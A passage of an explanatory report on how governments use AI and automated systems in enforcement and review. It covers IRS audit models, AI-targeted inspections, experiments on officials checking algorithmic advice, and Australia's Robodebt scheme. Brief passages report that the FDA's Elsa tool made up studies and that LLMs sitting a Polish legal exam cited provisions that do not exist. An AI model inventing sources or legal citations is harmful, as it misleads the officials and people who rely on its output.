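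The Australian National Audit Office, which examines public bodies for parliament, found similar gaps in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025). It judged the tax office's arrangements for AI only partly effective and found that 74% of the AI models in use had no completed data ethics assessment. That figure and TIGTA's two in five can't be used to rank the two countries, because the Australian figure covers every model in use and TIGTA's covers only a handful of high-impact ones. Both reviews examined how the agencies manage AI, so neither could show how often the models pick the wrong people.

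### Replacing staff with AI

While the IRS was losing these specialists, Treasury leaders expected AI to help make up for staff cuts across the agency (TIGTA, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would help do this and improve tax collection. TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) reports that the IRS's workforce fell by 25%, and Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that about 40% of IT staff and 80% of executives left in 2025.

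FedScoop searched the IRS's public AI list for "collections" and "enforcement" in January 2026 and found no matches. This is weak evidence that the plan to replace auditors' work with AI had no tools behind it, because the public list omits sensitive tools. GAO's fuller count for June 2025 included 43 uses for tax compliance and fraud detection, but only 18 were in operation, so most of the tools that might have done this work weren't yet usable.

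Enforcement revenue, which includes money from audits and from collecting unpaid tax bills, fell by roughly 5% in fiscal year 2025, according to Werfel. He compared this with annual increases of up to 15% under President Biden, Money reports. Werfel ran the IRS for part of that period, so he has a stake in the comparison. Total tax revenue still reached a record $5.3 trillion in fiscal year 2025 (Cohn, 2026, *IRS tax revenue reaches record high, but enforcement fell*).

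The staff cuts probably contributed to the 5% fall, since people still have to carry out audits and chase debts. But fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, months before the cuts, and audits can take years to bring in money. Some of the fall may therefore come from earlier decisions, and much of the damage from the cuts may appear only in later years. Congress had also taken back or blocked about two-thirds of the extra $79.4 billion it gave the IRS in 2022.

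This evidence doesn't establish whether AI helped or hurt enforcement. Enforcement revenue fell in fiscal 2025 despite the use of AI, but it might have fallen further without it. Record total revenue doesn't show that AI worked either, because most tax comes in without an audit, through employers' withholding and ordinary payments, and rises with wages and prices.

GAO found that the IRS collected technical measures of its models but did not track how much they contributed to the agency's goals. The IRS could learn more by comparing the extra tax per auditor hour from returns chosen by AI with that from returns chosen in other ways.

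Better selection can replace auditors only up to a point. One official told GAO that the IRS might never deploy a model for ranking returns because the programme might no longer have staff to audit them. Others warned that fewer audits would leave too little data to train new models or update old ones, for instance after a change in tax law. Without random audits, the IRS could no longer tell whether its models were choosing the right people, but these audits would be an obvious target for cuts because most of them find nothing.

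## Trials and simulations of AI-targeted inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, ran a programme that targeted dangerous sites and chose some of them at random for inspection. Because of the random choice, the workplaces OSHA inspected and those it passed over were alike on average beforehand, so researchers could compare them to measure the effect of an inspection. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, 9% below the about 27 that an average workplace would have had without one.

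Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to simulate other ways of choosing sites. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the sites where the model predicted that an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and nearly as many by inspecting those where it predicted the most injuries. They value either approach at up to $850 million. No inspector worked from these lists, so the doubling is only a simulated result, whereas the 9% comes from an experiment. The programme also covered workplaces that were already dangerous, so neither figure necessarily applies to ordinary ones.

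### Finding violations and preventing harm

An inspection can find plenty of violations and still prevent very little harm. Suppose OSHA can visit only one of these three workplaces:

| Workplace | Chance of finding a violation | Injuries without a visit | Injuries after a visit | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 90% | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Foundry | 60% | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Sawmill | 50% | 20 | 15 | 5 |

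An inspector might have to choose between visiting a warehouse, a foundry and a sawmill. The warehouse keeps bad records, which break the rules but rarely hurt anyone. The foundry is dangerous mainly because of heat and heavy loads, which an inspector can't do much about. The sawmill has unguarded blades, and its owner would fit guards after a visit. The inspector would go to the warehouse if she used a model that predicts violations, and to the foundry if she used one that predicts injuries. She would go to the sawmill only if the model predicted the effect of her visit.

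That model is harder to build, because nobody can observe the same sawmill both with and without a visit. Random inspections solve this problem. If OSHA visits 100 of 200 similar sawmills at random, and those average 15 injuries while the others average 20, a visit prevents about five injuries. Records of ordinary inspections don't allow this comparison, because inspectors didn't choose those sites at random.

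In the OSHA study, predicting injuries did nearly as well as predicting prevented injuries, so the distinction mattered less than it does in the table. This would be expected if inspections cut injuries by a similar percentage everywhere, because a 9% cut prevents more injuries at a workplace with 40 than at one with 20. But many inspection models predict violations, which may be a much worse guide to harm than injuries are.

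*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019) concludes that the city's food inspection programme succeeds at identifying violations but fails at its main purpose of reducing them and protecting the public. The analysis could not establish whether the model had helped inspectors find violations sooner, because it compared results from before and after the model was introduced. In that time, restaurants had opened and closed, and inspectors may have become stricter.

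A model can also find harm that breaks no rule. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, tested a model that detects manure on Wisconsin fields in satellite images. Manure spread in winter can run off frozen ground into rivers. In February and March 2023, the state regulator and an environmental group separately checked the model's detections and found it about equally accurate. However, 82% of the dumping that the regulator confirmed was not covered by the rules, which in those months restrict large farms but exempt those with fewer than 1,000 "animal units". The regulator had little enthusiasm for keeping the tool, while the environmental group liked it. A regulator could still use the finding to show lawmakers where the rules miss a practice they meant to restrict.

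### From simulation to field test

The largest simulated gain is in water pollution inspections. American regulators oversee more than 300,000 facilities under the Clean Water Act and inspect fewer than 10% of them a year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring*. *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring* (Hino, Benami and Brooks, 2018) used past inspections to predict which facilities would fail an inspection. Sending inspectors to the riskiest facilities would find about seven times as many violations as current practice does.

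In the scenario with the fewest constraints, the plan found about seven times as many violations as current practice. When the researchers added more constraints, which could include limits on budgets and on how often inspectors visit a site, it found only twice as many. The added constraints therefore removed about five-sixths of the gain.

Constraints like these are common. If the law requires a visit to every large plant every few years, inspectors have to visit each one regardless of its score. Borst (2026), in *Watchdog*, reports that inspections of large hazardous-waste producers were 20% below quota from 2020 to 2024. An agency that can't complete its required visits has few other inspections that a model could help allocate.

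The water study also has the selection problem that affects tax audits, because past inspections may not represent the facilities nobody visited. Researchers working with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) addressed this problem by field-testing a model they had built to find severe hazardous-waste violations. Their simulation had suggested that the model would raise the hit rate, the share of inspections that find a severe violation, by 46%, but their data covered only about 2% of sites. In the national field test, the EPA and the model each chose half of the facilities to inspect. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment* reports that the model's hit rate was 79% higher than the EPA's.

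Simulated gains don't always shrink in practice. One possible reason is that in the simulation the model could choose only among sites the EPA had already decided to inspect, while in the field test it could also choose other sites. The E&E Lab, the University of Chicago research group that developed the model, says EPA regulators were unconvinced until the field test, after which the agency adopted the model nationwide. The lab reports a gain of 82%. It has an interest in the result, but a direct comparison in the field is much better evidence than a simulation. The test measured violations rather than pollution prevented. The model also chose its half of the sites outright, so the test couldn't show what happens when inspectors are free to ignore it.

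Trials that compare two targeting methods need careful design. If researchers give each method half of the facilities and it still picks 100 sites, it has to go about twice as far down its list as it would in normal use. *Randomization Bias in Field Trials to Evaluate Targeting Methods* (2017) examines an alternative in which both methods rank all the facilities and researchers inspect a random sample of the sites that only one method would choose.

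Inspectors may also look harder at a site if they know it has a high score. Health departments in Las Vegas and Chicago avoided this when they tested FINDER, a model for detecting foodborne illness, in 2016 and 2017. *Machine-learned epidemiology* (2018) reports that inspectors didn't know which visits the model had prompted. The model prompted only 132 of nearly 11,000 inspections, though, so the test shows little about how it would perform if it directed most of an agency's work.

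### Inspectors who overrule the list

Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, studied what inspectors do when they have a choice. They ran their pilot in early 2016 in a large, unnamed American city, probably Boston. Inspectors there had to visit every restaurant twice a year but reached only about 40% of them.

Each inspector first ranked the restaurants she intended to visit. The city then added the top picks of two algorithms. A simple one ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, and a more complex one also used reviews and other data from Yelp. The city shuffled all the picks into one list and asked inspectors to work down it. The city told them that some additions came from data, but not that an algorithm had chosen them.

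The study scored violations by severity, from one point for a building defect to five for a problem such as poor refrigeration. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points. The average was about 11.8 for restaurants that only the complex algorithm had ranked highly, and 11.7 for those that only the simple algorithm had. The sample was too small to show that the two algorithms were equally good, but a city could evidently gain a lot from using its own old records.

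Inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had picked, but less than 30% of those that only one algorithm had picked. Across these groups, the restaurants they visited averaged about 8.0 points. Following the shuffled list would have raised that average to about 8.8, if the restaurants they skipped were as dirty as similar ones they visited. On this rough estimate, the inspectors gave up about two-fifths of the improvement they could have made over their own picks by following the list.

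Skipping the algorithms' picks is the reverse of automation bias. Inspectors most often cited distance as the reason, since the algorithms did not account for travel. But an unvisited algorithm pick was often closer than the restaurant they went to next. The restaurants they chose were also not significantly more overdue for a visit. Inspectors may have relied on rules of thumb, such as that older businesses are dirtier. Their own picks had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' picks. They may instead have known something useful about the restaurants they skipped, but the study cannot test this because it has no inspection results for those restaurants.

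The city later dropped the programme. Glaeser and colleagues also interviewed 29 inspection departments, all of which let inspectors decide where to go. One department reported that 39% of its 36 inspectors never used the algorithm's recommendations. In the published version, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) extended the interviews to 55 departments and again concluded that better predictions had not led to better decisions.

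Officials in Hangzhou, China, followed their model more closely but did not use much of its information. In October 2024 they planned 100 batches of food samples by their own judgement and another 100 with the help of AI risk scores. *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9 batches failed under the manual plan and 11 under the AI-guided one. This difference could easily be due to chance.

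The officials used the scores only to decide which types of site to sample. They took no samples from the four types of shop that scored below 0.1, and 13 to 15 batches from each of the other seven types of site. None of the 14 batches from wholesale markets failed, where the score was only 0.18. Three of the 15 from farmers' markets, which scored highest, did. If the officials had taken the 14 wholesale batches from farmers' markets instead, they would have found about three more failures at the same rate. They sampled farmers' markets, the riskiest type of site, less under the AI-guided plan than under their manual plan, in which they had taken 37 batches there and found seven failures.

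Field trials from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. The Wisconsin and Hangzhou results came out in those years, but the trials took place earlier. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a proposed trial that would give EPA inspectors access to Clean Air Act risk scores in stages, then measure whether inspectors use the scores and what happens to pollution. The proposal was part of a winter 2026 funding round, and the trial has no results yet.

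### Fairness rules

An agency may also refuse to follow a ranking because it would concentrate inspections in one place. Suppose a city can make 100 visits, and high-scoring restaurants have serious violations 30% of the time in the north and 20% in the south. Sending every inspector north would find 30 violations, while splitting the visits equally would find 25. The city may reasonably accept finding five fewer so that inspections also protect diners in the south.

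The ranking may be unfair. Chicago's model used the group of inspectors assigned to a restaurant as one of its predictors, so a restaurant with strict inspectors could look riskier than an equally clean one with more lenient inspectors. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2021) found that detection times for critical violations differed between inspector groups and between parts of the city. Attempts to even out these times worked largely by moving all of one group's inspections earlier or later.

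The bias can run in the opposite direction from the one in tax audits. Ho, a law professor at Stanford, found that proposals to target food inspections with big data would shift inspections away from minority and immigrant areas. Customers there would have less protection, though restaurant owners would deal with fewer inspectors. Benami, Whitaker and colleagues show in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance* that the way developers design a risk model for water pollution can create or reduce such disparities.

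### Firms that learn to look safe

Firms can also change their behaviour to get a lower score. Suppose OSHA inspects factories that report more than seven injuries. A factory that has 12 injuries but reports six avoids inspection, while one that honestly reports eight is inspected. If OSHA then trains a model on these reports, the model will rate factories like the dishonest one as safe.

This concern predates machine learning. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* says that targeting by injury rate alone led OSHA to inspect many compliant firms and miss dangerous ones, including some that reported inaccurately. Businesses can game even good measures of past violations. A restaurant that knows its record determines when it is next inspected has a reason to clean up, but also a reason to dispute every entry with the inspector.

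These studies provide little evidence of how much gaming by firms would reduce the gains. The restaurant and Hangzhou trials lasted only weeks, and the simulations use records from before firms had a new score to game. Hino and colleagues considered gaming when they designed their inspection plans, but a simulation can't show how factory managers would actually try to game them.

A regulator can defend itself by inspecting some sites at random and by using data that firms don't control, such as satellite images. Random visits also give it information that doesn't depend on the firms' reports or its own model. Automated checks on the reports may help too. Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton (2026), in *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance*, found that a programme of this kind made pollution reports more complete and reduced discharges, although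 reported violations rose. States also seem to have targeted inspections better, by focusing on plants with recent violations, but the study can't show how much of the improvement came from that.

### Why document review is harder to test

The best of these trials are good evidence that inspectors can find more violations per visit when a model, rather than officials, chooses which sites to inspect. They are much weaker evidence about LLMs that read documents. An inspection or tax audit shows whether the prediction that led to it was right, but there is no such routine check on an LLM's summary of a file.

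Using AI to target inspections also delegates less judgement than using it to summarise files. If a model picks the wrong factory, the inspector can still judge the site for herself when she gets there, whereas a summary determines much of what a reviewer knows about the file.

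## Experiments on officials who check AI advice

Regulators usually answer criticism of their AI by saying that an official checks its output. The FDA says this about Elsa, its AI tool, which has made up studies. Banks and drug companies can say the same about their own AI. Experiments can test whether people catch AI errors by giving them advice the researchers know is wrong and counting how many follow it.

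### Dutch experiments with advice about teachers

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments of this kind in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. If people defer more to machines than to human experts, the first group should have followed the prediction more often.

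Participants were no more likely to follow advice from AI than advice from a person, either in the first experiment, with 605 people, or in the second, with 904. Both groups may still have followed bad advice too often. An official might trust a colleague's mistaken memo as much as a mistaken summary from an LLM.

The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed advice more readily when it predicted poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. This is selective acceptance, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype.

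Selective acceptance can make a process unfair even when the tool treats groups equally. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 100 benefit claimants in each of two equally large groups. Officials overrule 60 of the wrong flags in one group but only 40 in the other, which they already distrust. After the review, 40 people in the first group and 60 in the second are still wrongly flagged.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may already have been less prone to selective acceptance before the scandal, or may have known which answers would look bad. The evidence for selective acceptance comes from members of the public, so it is only indirect evidence about officials.

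The experiments also made checking unusually easy, because participants already had the evidence that contradicted the prediction. An FDA reviewer reading a summary from Elsa would have to find such evidence.

### Officials and experts in other studies

Future army officers also resisted bad advice better than the public did. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave identification tasks with AI advice to cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and to members of the public. When the task was easy and the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public, after adjusting for other differences between the groups. These results are encouraging, but officials are much less likely to notice wrong advice when a case is hard.

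Some evidence also comes from a working office, a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time some of the scores were wrong, and staff overrode many of the wrong ones, according to research cited in Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Staff could compare the score with what the caller had told them, which probably helped.

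These results fit the pattern in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. All four studies that found no bias gave experts a task from their own field, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. The survey's counts are approximate, because its breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, but it still gives good reason not to assume that a tax inspector will behave like these online workers.

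The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Office software often requires similar extra effort, because an official can accept a drafted paragraph with one click but has to open the file to correct it.

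Trials in which officials check an LLM's work on regulatory or legal files are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. One of the closest is *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), in which LLMs sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The examining committee found that the models' written rulings cited provisions that don't exist, such as Article 514(4) of the procurement law. One comment was that a ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

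The committee caught these errors, but examiners are paid to look for faults and have no backlog of real cases. The exam therefore shows that experts can catch such errors when they read closely, but not how often a busy official would catch them. The models included GPT-4.1, which is now old, and newer ones probably invent fewer provisions.

### How many errors get past a reviewer

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of aviation, medicine and the military by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people skip independent checks most when they are under mental strain. Suppose an agency's AI makes an error in 50 of 1,000 files, and a reviewer catches 60% of these errors and misses 20. If the agency then halves her time per file, and the added strain means she catches only 40%, she misses 30.

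The detection rates in this table are made up, since nobody has published real ones for regulators:

| Situation | Files | AI errors | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full time per file | 1,000 | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Half the time | 1,000 | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| Half the time, twice the files | 2,000 | 100 | 40% | 60 |
| Better AI, less alert reviewer | 1,000 | 10 | 20% | 8 |

An agency with a backlog will probably use the saved time to process more files, as in the third row. The reviewer works the same hours as before, but three times as many errors reach the public. That may still be an improvement if officials without AI would have made 40 errors per 1,000 files, or if the extra 1,000 people would otherwise have waited a year for an answer.

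The agency may not notice that the review has got worse. When a reviewer catches 40% of the AI's errors instead of 60%, they correct 20 files per 1,000 instead of 30. A manager who sees only the number of corrections could easily conclude that the AI has improved.

Reviewers also introduce errors by changing outputs that were right. If the AI makes an error in a share $e$ of $N$ files, and the reviewer catches a share $d$ of those errors but wrongly changes a share $f$ of the correct files, then

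$$\text{errors left} = N\,[\,e(1-d) + (1-e)f\,]$$

With $N = 1{,}000$, $e = 0.05$, $d = 0.6$ and $f = 0.01$, the total is about 30 errors instead of 20. In the last row of the table, the reviewer would catch two errors and create about ten, so the agency would make fewer mistakes without her. It might still want an official to look at each file so that someone can explain the decision.

The last row assumes that reviewers who rarely see an error stop looking for them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) includes a similar model, in which judges follow an algorithm's score less as they see more errors. If that is right, an experiment that plants errors in a third of the files would make reviewers more suspicious than they would be in an office where one file in 20 is wrong, and so would overstate the share of errors that reviewers in the office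 would catch.

### Green's case against relying on human review

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and he argues that such policies can make things worse. He starts from the claim that people can't do what the policies require. The policies rely on officials to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and he thinks the evidence suggests that they don't.

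This seems too strong as a general claim. The cadets and the hotline staff caught many errors, and if an AI makes 50 errors, a reviewer who catches 60% of them is well worth having. Green's complaint that governments rely on human oversight without testing it is better supported.

He argues that the promise of human review leads people to accept faulty tools. In 2016, for instance, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing, partly because a judge remained free to disagree with it. An agency can answer almost any complaint about a tool by promising that a person will review its output, without fixing the tool.

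The amount of harm depends on what the agency would have done without the policy. The policy does harm if a tax authority keeps a bad model only because officials check its results. But if political leaders had ordered the authority to use AI anyway, dropping the check would only let more errors through. Nobody seems to have measured how often agencies adopt a tool only because they expect officials to review its output, so this is the least certain part of the argument.

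When a reviewed decision turns out to be wrong, the agency and the company that sold the AI tool can blame the official who approved it, even if she had only two minutes per file. A named official also gives the person affected someone to question, but this helps only if the official has read enough of the file to answer.

Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its planned human review works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the tool. Doing this for all of the IRS's 225 AI uses would take years, though an agency could limit it to the uses with serious effects on people. The demand for evidence is sensible even if one rejects the rest of his argument, because an agency that cites human review as its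 safeguard should be able to say what share of errors its reviewers catch.

### Lost skill among doctors

Long use of the tool may also make reviewers worse at catching errors. The best-known evidence concerns doctors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on.

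The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

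This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Since AI normally raises detection, a change in the patients could help explain both lower rates.

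Differences in patients' age and sex don't explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, and the later group contained more men, who have adenomas more often. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), still advises caution about concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on such a system become less motivated and focused when they work without it. A lapse in concentration might be easy to reverse. All the doctors had trained without AI, so the study can't show what happens to people who learn the job with it from the start.

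Finding growths on a screen is very different from reading a toxicology report, so this is only weak evidence about regulators. Engstrom and colleagues propose that agencies test their staff on random cases without the tool. An agency that does this would also need measurements from before the tool arrived, which it can't collect once everyone has been using it for a year. The FDA gave Elsa to all its employees at once, and so lost an easy chance to compare those who had it with those who didn't.

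### What reviewers need

Most obviously, reviewers need enough time to read the files they check. An agency can't expect much from them if it allows five minutes for a file that takes an hour to read. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

A reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the tool. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied on AI less when they had to decide before seeing its advice. For an official, this means reading the file first, which uses up most of the time the tool was meant to save, so an agency could reserve it for the most serious cases. Explanations from the AI take less of the official's time, but they reduce over-reliance only when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone.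 Otherwise, they can increase it. A link to the exact page of a trial report should help, but a fluent paragraph of reasons may only make the answer more persuasive.

Reviewers must also be free to refuse the advice. If an official has to write a page of reasons whenever she disagrees with the AI and nothing when she agrees, she will probably agree more often. Too much freedom is also a problem. Restaurant inspectors in the American city pilot skipped most of the algorithms' suggestions and seem to have found fewer violations as a result. An agency could ask for a short reason whether the official agrees or disagrees, so that both take about the same amount of work.

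Finally, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong, which happens automatically with tax audits but not with summaries. An agency that plants errors in a few files to test its reviewers can tell each reviewer afterwards which errors they missed. The planted errors should be about as rare and as hard to spot as real ones, or reviewers will learn to look for the wrong things.

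## How Australia's Robodebt scheme worked and was stopped

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government removed officials from most of its checks on past welfare payments and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used a fixed calculation that spread a person's pay evenly over the year. Because it didn't use machine learning, it is poor evidence of how often a risk score or an LLM goes wrong. It is much more useful for understanding how a government keeps using a faulty automated system after its own staff have noticed the fault.

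The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) provides the fullest account. This public inquiry obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

### How averaging creates a debt

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what she earned in each fortnight. The tax office only had the total an employer had paid her over a period, which could be the whole financial year. Robodebt divided that total equally among the fortnights in the period.

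Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefit. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

The system then treats the difference between the benefit she received and the benefit due on the averaged income as a debt. In simplified form, if $B(x)$ is the benefit payable on fortnightly income $x$, $r_t$ is the income she reported in fortnight $t$, $Y$ is the employer's total and $n$ is the number of fortnights it covers, then

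$$\text{debt} = \sum_{t}\,\left[\,B(r_t) - B(Y/n)\,\right]$$

where the sum covers the fortnights on benefit. Say the full benefit is A$500 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. She received A$500 a fortnight, but the benefit due on A$1,000 would be only A$50. The system concludes that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, and a 10% penalty could bring the bill to A$6,435. She actually owes nothing.

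If her employer had given the exact dates of the job, the same formula would have divided A$26,000 by 13, put all the income before her claim and produced no debt. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount throughout the period. Social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students rarely do, partly because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

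Officials had figures showing that averaging raised debts. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), debts were 13.06% higher with averaging than without it in an internal summary from December 2014, based on 866,857 records. An average increase of 13% can include many people whose debts hardly changed and others, like the woman in the example, whose whole debt was false, so it may have looked more tolerable than it was.

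### Moving the work to claimants

Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, and it had caused few complaints because they investigated first. Each year the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, picked about 20,000 files with large mismatches between tax and benefit records. An official read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, made the employer supply detailed pay records. Officials used averaging only when these steps failed.

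In November 2014 an official found that 260,000 people had mismatches for a single year, but that the department had enough staff for only about 30,000 reviews. Robodebt was meant to clear this backlog by having claimants investigate the mismatches themselves.

Under the new scheme, people received a letter and had to go online to explain the mismatch. The system averaged their income if they didn't reply, couldn't supply acceptable details, or confirmed that the employer's total was correct. The total often was correct, and nobody had warned them that confirming it could create a debt. To avoid averaging, they had to prove what they had earned in each fortnight, sometimes from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months.

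Many people never saw the letter because the department sent it to an old address. Staff had also left the compliance team's phone number off the letter so that people would reply online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that most people would end up with averaged debts. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had averaged debts, 76% of the people in the online scheme.

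From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week without having properly evaluated the pilot. It had previously reviewed that many files in a year.

The old reviews worked because officials obtained pay records that the tax data didn't contain. Robodebt removed both the officials and that independent evidence. Having an official approve each debt at the end wouldn't have helped much if she saw only the yearly total in the tax data.

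The consequences could be severe even for people who cooperated. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that in 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She said it left her unable to pay for her daughter's medical care.

### Legal warnings before the launch

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy. On 7 November 2014 one of its policy officers advised that averaging did not comply with the law. He couldn't see how anyone would defend the resulting debts in court, and he warned that the department couldn't risk any of them reaching a tribunal. On 18 December an in-house lawyer also advised, in a single sentence, that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

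At this point Social Services had the information, but Human Services was designing the scheme. Two Social Services officials later testified to the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had found the proposal laughable, or so bad that they wanted to swear. Neither told Human Services this at the time.

In February 2015 officials warned Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, that the scheme would need a change in the law. On 20 February he approved further work on it, including on the legal change. Eleven days later, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It left out averaging and falsely claimed that the department would assess income the same way as before.

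Cabinet's expenditure committee approved the proposal on 25 March. The committee could have stopped the scheme, but the document it was given concealed the averaging, which was the reason to stop it. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, later gave evidence to the National Anti-Corruption Commission that he had reworded the proposal to make it look as if there would be no averaging, although he always knew there would be.

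The Royal Commission attributes much of this to officials' eagerness to find savings for ministers. The government expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. To make averaging lawful, Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the terms on which people had received benefits, and the measure would certainly have met opposition.

### The ombudsman's report

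The fault became public within months of the full launch. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers ran many stories about wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, explained the problem with averaging in a letter to the responsible minister. Ministers now had the information and the power to stop the scheme, but they defended it and attacked its critics in the media.

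The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened his own inquiry. He could demand explanations and make recommendations, but he couldn't cancel a debt. Social Services first sent him new legal advice that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The advice cited no statute or case. When he asked for earlier advice, officials sent the 2014 opinion and falsely told him that Human Services had since changed the scheme to address the concern.

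In April 2017 the ombudsman reported many technical problems but concluded that the scheme's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". He also found that its debts were accurate based on the available information. That second finding missed the main fault, which was that averaging could be arithmetically correct and still give the wrong earnings. In the example, A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000, but the woman earned nothing while on benefit.

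Officials misled the ombudsman, but this only partly explains his report. He had the 2014 advice before he published, and the department's explanation for setting it aside made little sense, since people could already correct the tax data under the original proposal. Human Services staff also contributed a good deal to the report. He raised the legal question again in 2018, but the department persuaded him to leave it out of his 2019 follow-up report.

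The 2017 report probably made the scheme harder to stop than if there had been no investigation. For the next two years, ministers cited it as proof that Robodebt was lawful, including in response to a Senate committee that had criticised the scheme. *Accountability and justice*, the final report of a later inquiry by the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs, has a section on the deliberate withholding of information. Senators could publicise the problem and call for a royal commission, but they couldn't cancel the debts.

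### Rulings the department ignored

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, unlike the ombudsman, could set a debt aside. Several of its members did so, ruling that averaging alone couldn't prove a person owed money. These rulings were correct, and Human Services received them years before the scheme ended.

However, each ruling settled only one person's case. The department obtained other evidence about that person's income, recalculated the debt and went on averaging everyone else's income. The law required the department to pay due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. Its agreements with Social Services also called for it to refer significant legal disagreements to them for a possible appeal, but it didn't. An appeal would have tested averaging before a higher tier of the tribunal, where a defeat would have been harder to ignore. The tribunal didn't publish its first-tier rulings, so the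 next claimant usually had no way to find out that someone else had won.

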